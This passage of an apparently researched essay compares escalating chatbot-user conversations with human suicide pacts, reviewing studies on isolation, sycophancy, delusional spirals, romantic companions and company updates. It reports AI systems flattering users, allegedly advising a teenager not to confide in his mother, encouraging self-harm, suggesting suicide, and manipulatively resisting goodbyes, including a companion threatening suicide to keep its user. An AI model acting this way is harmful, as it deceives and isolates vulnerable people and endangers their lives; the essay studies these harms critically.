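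Friends and relatives can also contribute to the isolation. Users in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* said that people reacted badly when they mentioned their companions, and the researchers found that this stigma led some users to reach out less. A parent who mocks the relationship may therefore learn less about it when the parent's view is most needed. Some of the same users had first turned to a companion as a safe way to practice talking to people, so the relationship can also lead to more contact with others.

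These accounts show that closure can happen, but not how often. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, gives a rough indication. It found that 2.1 percent of posts described damaged relationships with family or friends. The share of members affected could be much higher or lower, because most people don't post about every problem they have.

Chatbots also often encourage contact with other people. Fang and colleagues used a language model to label ChatGPT's replies in their trial. In the text version, an average of 23 percent of messages reminded the user of the value of human connection, and about 15 percent suggested a social activity. In about 4 percent of messages in the neutral voice and 3 percent in the engaging voice, ChatGPT overlooked the user's distress and did not suggest contacting someone.

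These results come from GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. A model can recommend human company in most short conversations and still discourage it in a few long ones, as the lawsuits allege. An average over 300,000 messages, many of them on assigned topics, would not reveal this.

### Which claim has more support?

The claim that chatbot relationships isolate people has more support than the claim that they shut others out, but only in a weak form. Lonely people do seem to turn to chatbots, and AI use probably displaces a little human contact, but most young users still have close friends. The evidence that chatbot relationships shut others out is limited to a plausible mechanism, one short experiment on people's expectations, and a collection of personal accounts. Testing this second claim still matters more for the comparison with suicide pacts, because someone can confide only in a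 chatbot without being isolated.

Nobody has measured whether telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts makes a person more or less likely to tell someone else. Zhang and colleagues analyzed conversations donated by Character.AI users and found suicidal thoughts in 18 percent of those with high self-disclosure. These conversations could save lives if they serve as practice for talking to a friend or a doctor, but they could also take the place of telling someone, in which case the people best able to help may never find out.

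Researchers could start with ordinary problems, which carry less risk. They could randomly assign a chatbot to suggest confiding in a particular friend or relative, or to make no such suggestion, and ask a week later whether the user had done so. They would also need to count people's close ties before and after months of companion use. These studies should include teenagers, since the trials by Fang and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues can't show what happens to a 14-year-old over a year.

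## Who leads when a person and a chatbot escalate together?

The best available chat logs suggest that users tend to start a dangerous escalation and chatbots then keep it going. However, most of these logs concern delusions, and no study has counted how often a chatbot is the first to mention suicide.

In a study of suicide pacts between people, Rosenbaum divided each pair into an instigator and a cooperator. When a person and a chatbot escalate together, the chatbot may lead by proposing death or pressing a hesitant user. The user may instead lead while the chatbot cooperates without objecting. The lead may also alternate, with each side going a little further than the other just did. A reader could often distinguish these cases from a full transcript.

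| What to look for | Chatbot leads | User leads, chatbot cooperates | Lead alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first mentions death | Often the chatbot | The user | Either |
| Who proposes acting on it | The chatbot | The user | Unclear, because the proposal builds up over many messages |
| Who objects | The user, if anyone | Nobody, or the chatbot briefly | Each at different times |
| What follows an objection | The chatbot returns to the idea | The user repeats it and the chatbot gives way | The side that objected later takes the idea up |

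What happens after one side objects is better evidence of who is leading than who spoke first. Sewell Setzer brought up suicide himself, and the character objected. When Jonathan Gavalas wrote that he was afraid to die, Gemini allegedly reassured him. If so, Gemini was leading at that moment, whoever had first mentioned death.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

A human cooperator may go along with a partner out of fear of being left, whereas a chatbot's agreement comes from its training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies. Developers use the scores to train a second model that predicts how people would rate any reply, then train the chatbot to give replies with high predicted ratings.

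Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how training on user ratings can produce sycophancy. People prefer information that confirms what they already believe. A rating captures that immediate preference but not whether the reply helped the person a month later. Training on ratings therefore favors agreement even when disagreement would help the user more.

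Roine and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after about a week, because it was too sycophantic, and that the company partly blamed its use of user feedback in training.

Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also seem to reward risky replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. But a rating model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

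A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful thinker. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of this, in which the user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. As a simpler, invented example, suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his sister dislikes him, or odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, and he is 78 percent sure. His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, he should still be at 10 percent.

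### How much chatbots agree, and with what

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Its broad definition of sycophancy includes attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas (37.5 percent of messages), which is plainly flattery, but also summarizing what the user had just said (36.3 percent), which a good therapist does too.

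Newer models were less sycophantic when tested on the same conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 589 stretches of these logs, giving it the original text up to one of the user's messages. The model wrote the next reply, and a second model scored it. Sycophancy appeared in 62.2 percent of the original replies and in 9.9 to 37.6 percent of the new ones.

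Some of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 35.5 percent when it received the same histories again. The researchers had picked these stretches because they contained harmful replies, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The excerpts in lawsuits probably have the same bias.

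A chatbot can avoid flattering a user and still fail to discourage harm. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6 percent of replies, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o. It discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 percent in the original logs. But the least sycophantic model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, discouraged harm only 5.0 percent of the time.

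Chatbots also protect users less well after a long message history. When 350 earlier messages were added to the conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. This is consistent with the drift expected in long conversations.

Agreeing with someone appears to be more dangerous than sympathizing with them. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 invented people in distress. Each person appeared in two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without, and the distress followed the same course in both. The six chatbots recognized distress about equally often in the two versions, but they steered the person toward help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present.

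The failures were associated with accepting the person's premises ("your sister clearly doesn't care about you"), not with validating the person's feelings ("that sounds painful"). Chatbots as a class have no fixed tendency to cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies, while three small open models did so in 53 to 61 percent.

Some kinds of agreement may also get past safeguards because they sound harmless. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users. For a depressed user, harmful replies were most common in a scenario about withdrawing from other people, at 46.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent in a scenario about using self-harm to cope. If real users get similar replies, Replika may support a person's isolation and then respond fairly safely to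 the explicit crisis that follows.

### Technological folie à deux

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the interaction, not from the user's vulnerability or the chatbot's sycophancy alone. Each side's messages reinforce the other's, as in the example of the complaint about a sister. The user may also grow more attached to the chatbot and see less of anyone who might disagree. Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification and compare its extreme form to folie à deux.

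To test the idea, they had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns. One played an office worker with some degree of paranoia, whose team had gone to lunch without inviting them. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

In 300 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a program playing the user, paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after allowing for each side's own earlier level. The two sides seemed to take turns leading, which shows that the loop can run between two programs. No human took part, and some of the chatbots were instructed to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their proposal as speculative.

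The parallel with human pairs is also loose. The user would typically have the idea first, and the chatbot would take it up as the dependent partner does. But a human follower might hold on to the belief for months, while a chatbot's apparent conviction disappears in a new session without stored memory. Chatbots also often reverse themselves too readily when a user challenges them.

### Objections to the comparison

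In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object to treating "AI psychosis" as a new disorder. The label covers people whose existing illness got worse, people who became ill for the first time, and people who fell in love with a chatbot. Writers have even applied it to Setzer and Adam Raine, whose cases, as publicly described, mainly involve despair. Delusions with the same content can belong to different illnesses. Someone who believes the neighbors are spying may have schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. A delusion about a chatbot could likewise belong to different illnesses that need different treatments.

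Nielsen and Osler suggest looking at a person's whole sense of what is real and shared, not only at false beliefs. Talking to an agreeable chatbot feels like checking one's view with someone else, so a user may feel in touch with a common world while moving into an increasingly private one. Nielsen and Osler call this existential drift, and it can occur without delusion or psychosis.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, accept the feedback account but dispute what the person and chatbot share. They argue that a chatbot has no beliefs, so the pair can share only the form of a relationship. In their example, which involves no emotion, a chatbot got a calculation wrong and, when the user asked why, replied that it had been lazy and overconfident. It explained the error as a person would, though it is not a person and could not have been lazy.

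Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that a lonely user may be caught in a double bind, because leaving feels like abandoning someone and staying requires ignoring that nobody is there. This could explain why reminding the user that the chatbot is an AI often fails to end the attachment. The argument is philosophical, and they do not test it on users.

Neither paper refutes the feedback loop. The loop requires only that a user's words affect the chatbot's replies and that those replies affect the user. It doesn't require a new psychiatric diagnosis or a chatbot with beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues say they use "belief" only as shorthand when they apply it to the chatbot.

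The objections make "folie à deux" a poor name for most suicidal conversations. Hopelessness is not necessarily a delusion, as the Italian pact showed. The term "mutual amplification" describes the process without implying psychosis. Nielsen and Osler's idea of drift may also fit a despairing user better than a model of false belief.

The user might have deteriorated even without the chatbot. People with psychosis have long built radio and television into their delusions, though the broadcasts didn't cause their illness. A chatbot could likewise echo a user's worsening state of mind without making it worse. To find out whether it did, researchers need evidence on how users change after particular replies.

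### What the logs show about who leads

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labeled 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 percent of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion. The data overlap heavily with those in the study by Moore and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

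These shares don't show who influenced whom, so Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model. For a user's next message, it has the form

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

Here α is the baseline, *z*₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is that of the user's own. Each delusional message raises the relevant *z*, which then decays with every turn. The β values set the strength of each influence. A matching equation for the chatbot's messages brings the number of influences to four.

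| Influence | Immediate strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's own earlier messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on users started weaker and lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, with delusional messages roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply (*e*^1.09 ≈ 3).

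The model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo a user who is deteriorating anyway. But that influence is modest on average, multiplying the odds by about 1.5 (*e*^0.38).

The analysis also can't fully establish cause. If a user starts a role-play or a long discussion of a mystical theory, both sides will produce similar messages for a while, and the model may treat this similarity as influence. About a third of the user messages labeled as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters. All 19 people had severe experiences, so the results may not apply to ordinary users.

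If the pattern holds for hopelessness, which nobody has tested, the chatbot would be an unusual cooperator because it would keep returning to an idea the user introduced after the user's attention had moved on. A human partner can do this too, but usually has other concerns and gets tired.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar division of roles in a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude itself to classify the conversations. Only 0.076 percent, about one in 1,300, carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk, users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it. Claude more often confirmed what users already thought than invented something false. Most of the patterns they identified escalated as the conversation went on, and users rarely checked the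 claims against reality.

There is much less evidence about suicide specifically. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4 percent of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent, or about seven cases. They could not have counted cases in which the chatbot brought up suicide unprompted, because their list of behaviors had no category for it.

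For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They sorted the harmful exchanges by who began them and how directly the chatbot took part. When the user begins and the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to object, they call the chatbot an enabler. When the chatbot introduces a harmful idea for the user to act on, they call it an instigator, which is close to what the word means in research on pacts.

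In the excerpts about suicide, sometimes the user leads and sometimes Replika does. One user revealed a plan to die, and Replika answered with cheerful encouragement. In another excerpt, Replika suggested suicide, and the user was shocked. The researchers do not report how many of the 304 excerpts involving self-harm or suicide followed each pattern. Even a full count would not show what is typical, because users tend to post the strangest exchanges and some were deliberately testing Replika. Many of the excerpts also predate today's language models.

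The evidence therefore suggests that the user usually leads and the chatbot goes along, at least for distorted beliefs. It doesn't rule out cases where the chatbot leads, which could be rare and still account for some of the worst outcomes.

### When the lead changes hands, and the comparison with grooming

Counting messages can miss a change in who is leading that is obvious to a reader. Roine and colleagues examine the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks asked for reality checks several times over three weeks. When he doubted himself because he had not finished high school, ChatGPT compared him to famous inventors who had no formal education. When the authorities ignored his warnings about the discovery, ChatGPT told him a security agency was probably watching him.

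Brooks had started the conversation, but by then he was objecting and ChatGPT was generating new reasons to continue. He finally asked another chatbot, Gemini, and its reply described ChatGPT's story as convincing but false. One outside opinion, even from a chatbot, was enough to help him break away. Brooks now campaigns on the issue and probably chose which parts of his logs to share.

The lead also shifted from person to chatbot in Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing. Roose first treated the chatbot as a person with feelings and suggested that its makers feared it. The chatbot declared its love only after he wrote that he trusted and liked it, but it then kept returning to its love for him when he tried to change the subject.

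Roine and colleagues compare some of the exchanges in the lawsuits to grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child into trust and dependence. Groomers flatter the child, show interest in the child's problems and criticize family and friends. The complaints quote ChatGPT using similar language. Adam Raine's family alleges that when he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, ChatGPT advised him not to open up to her for now. It allegedly told Zane Shamblin that he did not have to answer his parents' messages.

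If the quotations are accurate and fair, they are strong evidence that a chatbot can take the lead in isolating the pair from other people, even when the user was the first to mention suicide. Leading toward isolation is separate from leading toward death, so a transcript should be checked for both. The comparison also helps explain how a user can seem willing at every step while the chatbot is shaping the choices.

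But a groomer has a purpose and hides it. The complaints don't show that ChatGPT had any plan for these users, and a chatbot that flatters people and is always available could produce the same sentences without a plan. Roine and colleagues suggest that the model learned the pattern from grooming conversations in its training data, which is possible but untested. So "grooming" reasonably describes how some of the messages might affect a young person, but not what caused them.

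### An illustration of feedback

A small calculation can show how mirroring, a user's susceptibility and outside contact combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted the numbers to data. Let *H* be a user's hopelessness, set to 1 at the start. In each exchange, the chatbot mirrors a share *a* of it, and the user is moved by a share *b* of what the chatbot mirrors. This adds *abH*. Contact with other people removes a share *d*. After one exchange,

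*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ(1 − *d* + *ab*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the chatbot adds 0.24 to hopelessness in the first exchange. If outside contact removes 0.3, hopelessness falls to 0.94. If it removes only 0.1, hopelessness rises to 1.14, and the gap between the two cases grows over later exchanges.

| Outside correction (*d*) | Chatbot's mirroring (*a*) | User's susceptibility (*b*) | Multiplier per exchange | Hopelessness after 20 exchanges |
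|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.14 | About 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Hopelessness grows whenever *ab* is greater than *d*. The same user and chatbot can therefore be safe while the user sees friends and unsafe after the friends drop away. When *d* is 0.1, hopelessness shrinks only if the chatbot's mirroring, *a*, falls below one third. Halving *a* has the same effect as halving *b*, so it makes no sense to ask which side is responsible for the growth in this loop. But a developer can change *a* much more easily than anyone can change *b*, the susceptibility of a person in distress.

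The equation simplifies real conversations. Hopelessness has an upper limit, so it cannot always increase fourteenfold, and people's moods change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The equation also leaves out the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, which was the largest influence in the study by Mehta and colleagues. The value of *d* may also fall over time if the conversations replace some human contact.

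The equation also leaves out any hopelessness that starts with the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot adds 0.03 in every exchange. With *d* = 0.3, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, hopelessness settles at 0.03 / (0.3 − 0.24) = 0.5 instead of fading toward zero. Even if the chatbot stopped mirroring the user, hopelessness would settle at 0.1. Reducing sycophancy would help most when the user leads. When the chatbot leads, developers would also have to stop it from introducing hopeless ideas.

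## What do romance and the threat of separation add?

Romance seems to deepen people's attachment to a chatbot, and it makes talk of death harder to interpret. Nobody seems to have tested fairly whether romantic users end up worse off than other heavy users. The evidence about separation is stronger. When Replika abruptly changed its companions in 2023, distress in its online communities rose sharply and stayed high for most of a month.

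### How the relationships begin and deepen

Romance is more common on some services than on others. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with their companion. In Zhang and colleagues' one-year follow-up on Character.AI, only 3 to 4 percent of continuing users described a romantic or intimate partner.

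Most of what researchers know about how these relationships develop comes from interviews. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of the Chinese platform Rednote, mostly young women, whose relationships had lasted from one month to nearly five years. Ten of them also had a human partner. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) analyzed 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments on the same platform and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom had AI partners. They found that users confided readily in their companions and reported feeling more positive. The two studies share researchers and apparently at least one participant, so they aren't independent. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* covers 16 people from seven countries who had an AI partner when they were between 18 and 25.

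Many people began out of curiosity. Twenty-one of the 30 Rednote users mentioned the same influencer, who had posted about dating a ChatGPT persona. Others were lonely, under pressure from exams or getting over a breakup. Nineteen shaped the companion around an emotional need. One woman modeled hers on a violent former boyfriend she missed, and gradually made the character kinder.

Routine then deepened the relationships. One student in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* gave up video games and calls with friends to text her companion every night until she fell asleep. Another woman told only her companion about her depression because she thought her friends preferred her cheerful.

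Pang and colleagues asked participants whether their relationship with the chatbot was virtual or real. The relationships of the 12 who called it virtual had lasted a median of 4 months, compared with 16.5 months for the 8 who said it had started as virtual and become real. Time may make a companion seem more real, or people who never feel that it is real may lose interest and leave. Six participants eventually deleted their standing instructions to the chatbot because they wanted to treat it as an independent partner.

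Either the user or the chatbot can start the romance. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, describes a chatbot that thanked its "human partner" at the end of an essay. When the user asked what this meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. In another case, an 18-year-old woman using DeepSeek declared her love for three or four days while the chatbot told her to love someone in the real world. She wrote that these refusals were hurting her, and the chatbot eventually gave in, as chatbots also did with users' false beliefs.

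### Do romantic users fare worse?

A fair comparison would match romantic users with people who use a chatbot for friendship or entertainment, use it just as much, and had similar moods and social ties beforehand. The available data don't allow this. Only about a dozen of the 331 continuing users in the Character.AI follow-up described a romantic partner, too few to analyze separately.

Even for companionship in general, it is unclear whether heavy use makes things worse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the team's first survey, found a clearly wider gap in well-being among intensive users only when people named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots (−0.31). The difference disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship (0.01). When they identified it from people's conversations, the difference was small and could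 have been chance (−0.13, 95 percent confidence interval −0.32 to 0.05).

In an exploratory analysis, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that Replika users who had a romantic relationship with their companion felt closer to it than users who were just friends with theirs. This closeness could make losing the companion more painful, though it is not itself a harm.

Most people in the interview studies said their relationships had done them good. One student in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* called hers a trial run that gave her the confidence to make friends at college. Another woman took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her to. A woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues had thought about suicide after a breakup and said her companion had helped her feel confident again. A few reported benefits are less reassuring. One man counted stopping both medication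 and therapy as a success.

Pang and colleagues explain the mixed results by proposing that a companion amplifies the user's existing state, so that a recovering person recovers faster and a withdrawing person withdraws further. This fits all of their cases, but no outcome could contradict the theory if researchers decide after the interview whether a person was growing or avoiding others. To test it, they would need to measure people's tendencies before the relationship began and then predict who would do badly.

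Most romantic users may come to no serious harm, and nothing in these studies contradicts that. But small studies would probably miss a rare harm. If one romantic user in 100 had a severe crisis, the 46 people in the two main interview samples would include no such case 63 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁶). People who volunteer to discuss a relationship may also be happier with it than those who don't. The evidence so far doesn't justify treating romance by itself as a warning sign.

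### When a story hides a risk

Romantic role-play can give an ordinary phrase several meanings. "Coming home" may be part of a story about a couple who share a house, a metaphor for how safe the conversation feels, or a sign that the user is thinking about suicide and expects to join the companion. "Crossing over" and "being together" are ambiguous in the same way. A model that stays in character is likely to agree warmly whichever meaning the user intends.

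Wang and colleagues recount that the chatbot character Sewell Setzer talked to objected when he wrote openly about suicide. When he later wrote about coming home, it replied with an affectionate invitation. A safeguard that detects plain statements about suicide may therefore miss figurative ones, even when the same user has made plain ones earlier.

Asking users what they meant won't always settle the matter, because some of them move between fiction and belief. Pang and colleagues compare romantic role-play to a game whose players know it is a game and agree to act as if it were real. Participants worked to keep the game going. When one companion forgot their shared past, its user knew the chatbot had run out of memory, but she wrote a car crash and amnesia into the story so that she wouldn't have to admit it.

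Four of the 16 people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* either wondered whether their AI companion could exist beyond the screen, in this life or after death, or firmly believed it could. One man expected to be with his companion after he died, and another wondered whether he might be. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either man was planning suicide. Many religious people also expect to meet someone after death without being suicidal.

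Distress may make it harder for people to separate fiction from belief. One participant said that when he is depressed, he starts to think his companion is a real person who can help him. Another was cycling home in tears when he thought he heard a noise, and he stopped to look around in case his companion had come to find him. These are only two accounts, but they suggest that a phrase someone uses playfully when they feel well could be closer to a literal belief when they are distressed.

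False alarms are also possible. Some users call a model update a murder, or say that a companion died when its files stopped working. An alarm triggered by these words would often go off when nobody was thinking about suicide. Still, someone who describes an update this way has lost something important to them and may need support with that loss.

### What happens when a company changes a companion

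Researchers can test the effect of a threatened separation better with chatbots than with human suicide pacts, where they have to look for the threat after the event. A company may change every user's companion on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any one user's mood.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Companions that had reciprocated now bluntly changed the subject. Users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

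De Freitas and colleagues used language models to classify 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. The posts per day and the negative share in this table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative share of all posts | 25% | 38% |

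The sixfold rise in negative posts partly reflects a fourfold rise in posts overall, so the rise in the negative share is the better measure. That share barely moved in the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. Neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates therefore explains the change.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that mental health posts rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total, and that some users described suicidal thoughts. If these percentages refer to the same set of posts, the number of mental health posts rose from about 4 to about 63.

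This is good evidence that changing a companion can cause distress. But the 3,784 people who posted were a tiny fraction of Replika's users, and no one measured whether suicide attempts increased. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but anger, fear and surprise were not significantly less common. Some of the anger was probably about losing a feature people had paid for.

Replika restored the feature seven weeks later for people who had joined before February. A company can reverse a separation it has caused, which a couple facing serious illness can seldom do. The Reddit data end in February, so they can't show whether the reversal helped.

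The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, users expected to mourn their companion (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favorite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing Replika, so grief set the companion apart. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, which probably attracted devoted users.

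The evidence about GPT-4o is mainly testimony. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of the campaign to keep the model. People who had regarded it as a companion could experience its withdrawal as a betrayal, or as the death of someone irreplaceable. Those who join such a campaign are probably among the most attached users, so their accounts can't show how a typical user reacted.

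Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in late 2025. There seems to be no before-and-after study of those teenagers, which is a serious gap. They are close in age to Setzer, who had lost access to his companion a few days before he died. The restriction may well have protected many of them, but suddenly losing a companion could still have been hard for the most attached.

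Smaller changes can hurt too. The young woman who used DeepSeek found that part of her conversation had disappeared, and later learned that she might never get it back. Five of the Rednote users said that losing their companion would feel like a bereavement. Some people prepare for such a loss by saving copies of their conversations, using several services or trying not to become too attached. Someone who can rebuild a companion elsewhere has more protection from separation than a husband or wife.

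Safety measures can also feel like a separation. One woman's companion, which ran on Claude, had promised to love her forever and told her that any Claude that seemed cold would not be hers. After a safety update, the companion declined intimate conversation and said that the company could change it at any time, and she and the companion argued. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* blamed the company or regulators for such changes, not the companion. This makes the company an outsider trying to part a couple, much like the disapproving parents in some pacts between young people. A user who sees the company that way may be less willing to listen to its warnings.

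Separation is often harmless when the user chooses it. One woman deleted her companion about two months after a breakup because she was seeing friends again and no longer needed the distraction. One man lost interest after his exams. But of the seven people who broke up with a companion, five later went back, and some said they had returned because they were lonely.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

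Some AI companions make it harder for users to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. In each conversation, a language model played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell, and two people judged whether the reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

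The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8 percent of all replies from the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, even though the conversations had lasted only a few minutes. The researchers attribute the difference between apps to their makers' intentions, since most of these companies earn more when people stay longer. The difference may also arise because the researchers talked to popular fictional characters on some apps, and a model imitating a dramatic character might produce the same lines without anyone planning it.

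To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People who received a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it described grabbing the user's arm, they stayed 63 seconds.

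The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but that figure is large partly because people did almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept them for less than a minute and a half longer. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra time. These participants had just started using the chatbot and were being paid. Someone who has loved a companion for a year might find the same reply much harder to ignore, or might have learned to dismiss it.

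Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how companions can resist separation in longer relationships. When one student said goodbye before deleting her companion, its reply made her wonder whether to keep the app. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third user's companion would block her after arguments. She used up her free messages trying to make peace and then had to pay for more.

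In the most serious case, a 21-year-old woman used a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a possessive character from a book. The companion insulted her and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, it begged her to stay and threatened suicide. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship. This is a single case, and the researchers saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share, so they can't say how often companions make such threats.

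Even a single case is troubling, because in the Italian pact the woman agreed to die after her partner's suicidal thoughts made her fear being left alone. A companion that threatens suicide puts its user in a similar position, responsible for keeping someone else alive. The woman whose companion did this left anyway, but leaving could be much harder for someone who believes that the companion exists beyond the app.

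## Can there be a pact when one party cannot die?

A suicide pact requires at least two parties who agree to die and intend to do it. A chatbot can't consent and has no life to lose. If it writes that it agrees, it has generated a likely continuation of the conversation, and nothing happens to it afterward. A person who dies by suicide after such an exchange has therefore not died in a pact.

That settles how to classify the death but doesn't explain it, because people act on their beliefs about a partner even when those beliefs are false.

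### Is belief in a shared fate enough?

Some human deaths only loosely fit the definition of a suicide pact. Naviaux and colleagues use the broader term "dyadic death", which includes cases where someone chooses to die after another person's death without any agreement between them. One person in the rural American study found a partner dead and then decided to die. In such a case the first partner has promised nothing, so any sense of a shared fate is in one person's mind. But the first partner has actually died, which a chatbot cannot do.

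A closer parallel is the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse who posed as a suicidal young woman on online suicide forums in the 2000s. He promised to die with people he met there but never intended to. He told police that he had made about ten such pacts and believed that about five of the people had died. His case shows that a person can enter what feels like a pact with an invented partner.

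It is less clear how much his promises contributed. The people he wrote to were already on suicide forums, and some might have died anyway. They also believed they were writing to a human. Most users of AI companions know they are talking to a program, even if some sometimes doubt it.

A partner's promise could affect a suicidal person in several ways, and some of them do not depend on the partner being mortal. It offers company to someone afraid of dying alone, which a chatbot can also do. It can create an obligation, because backing out would let the partner down. A user who feels guilty about closing an app might feel some of that obligation, though probably less than a wife whose husband is waiting for her answer. An agreement also removes someone who might have intervened. A chatbot that stops objecting has the same effect if the user has told no one else, whatever the user believes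 about the chatbot.

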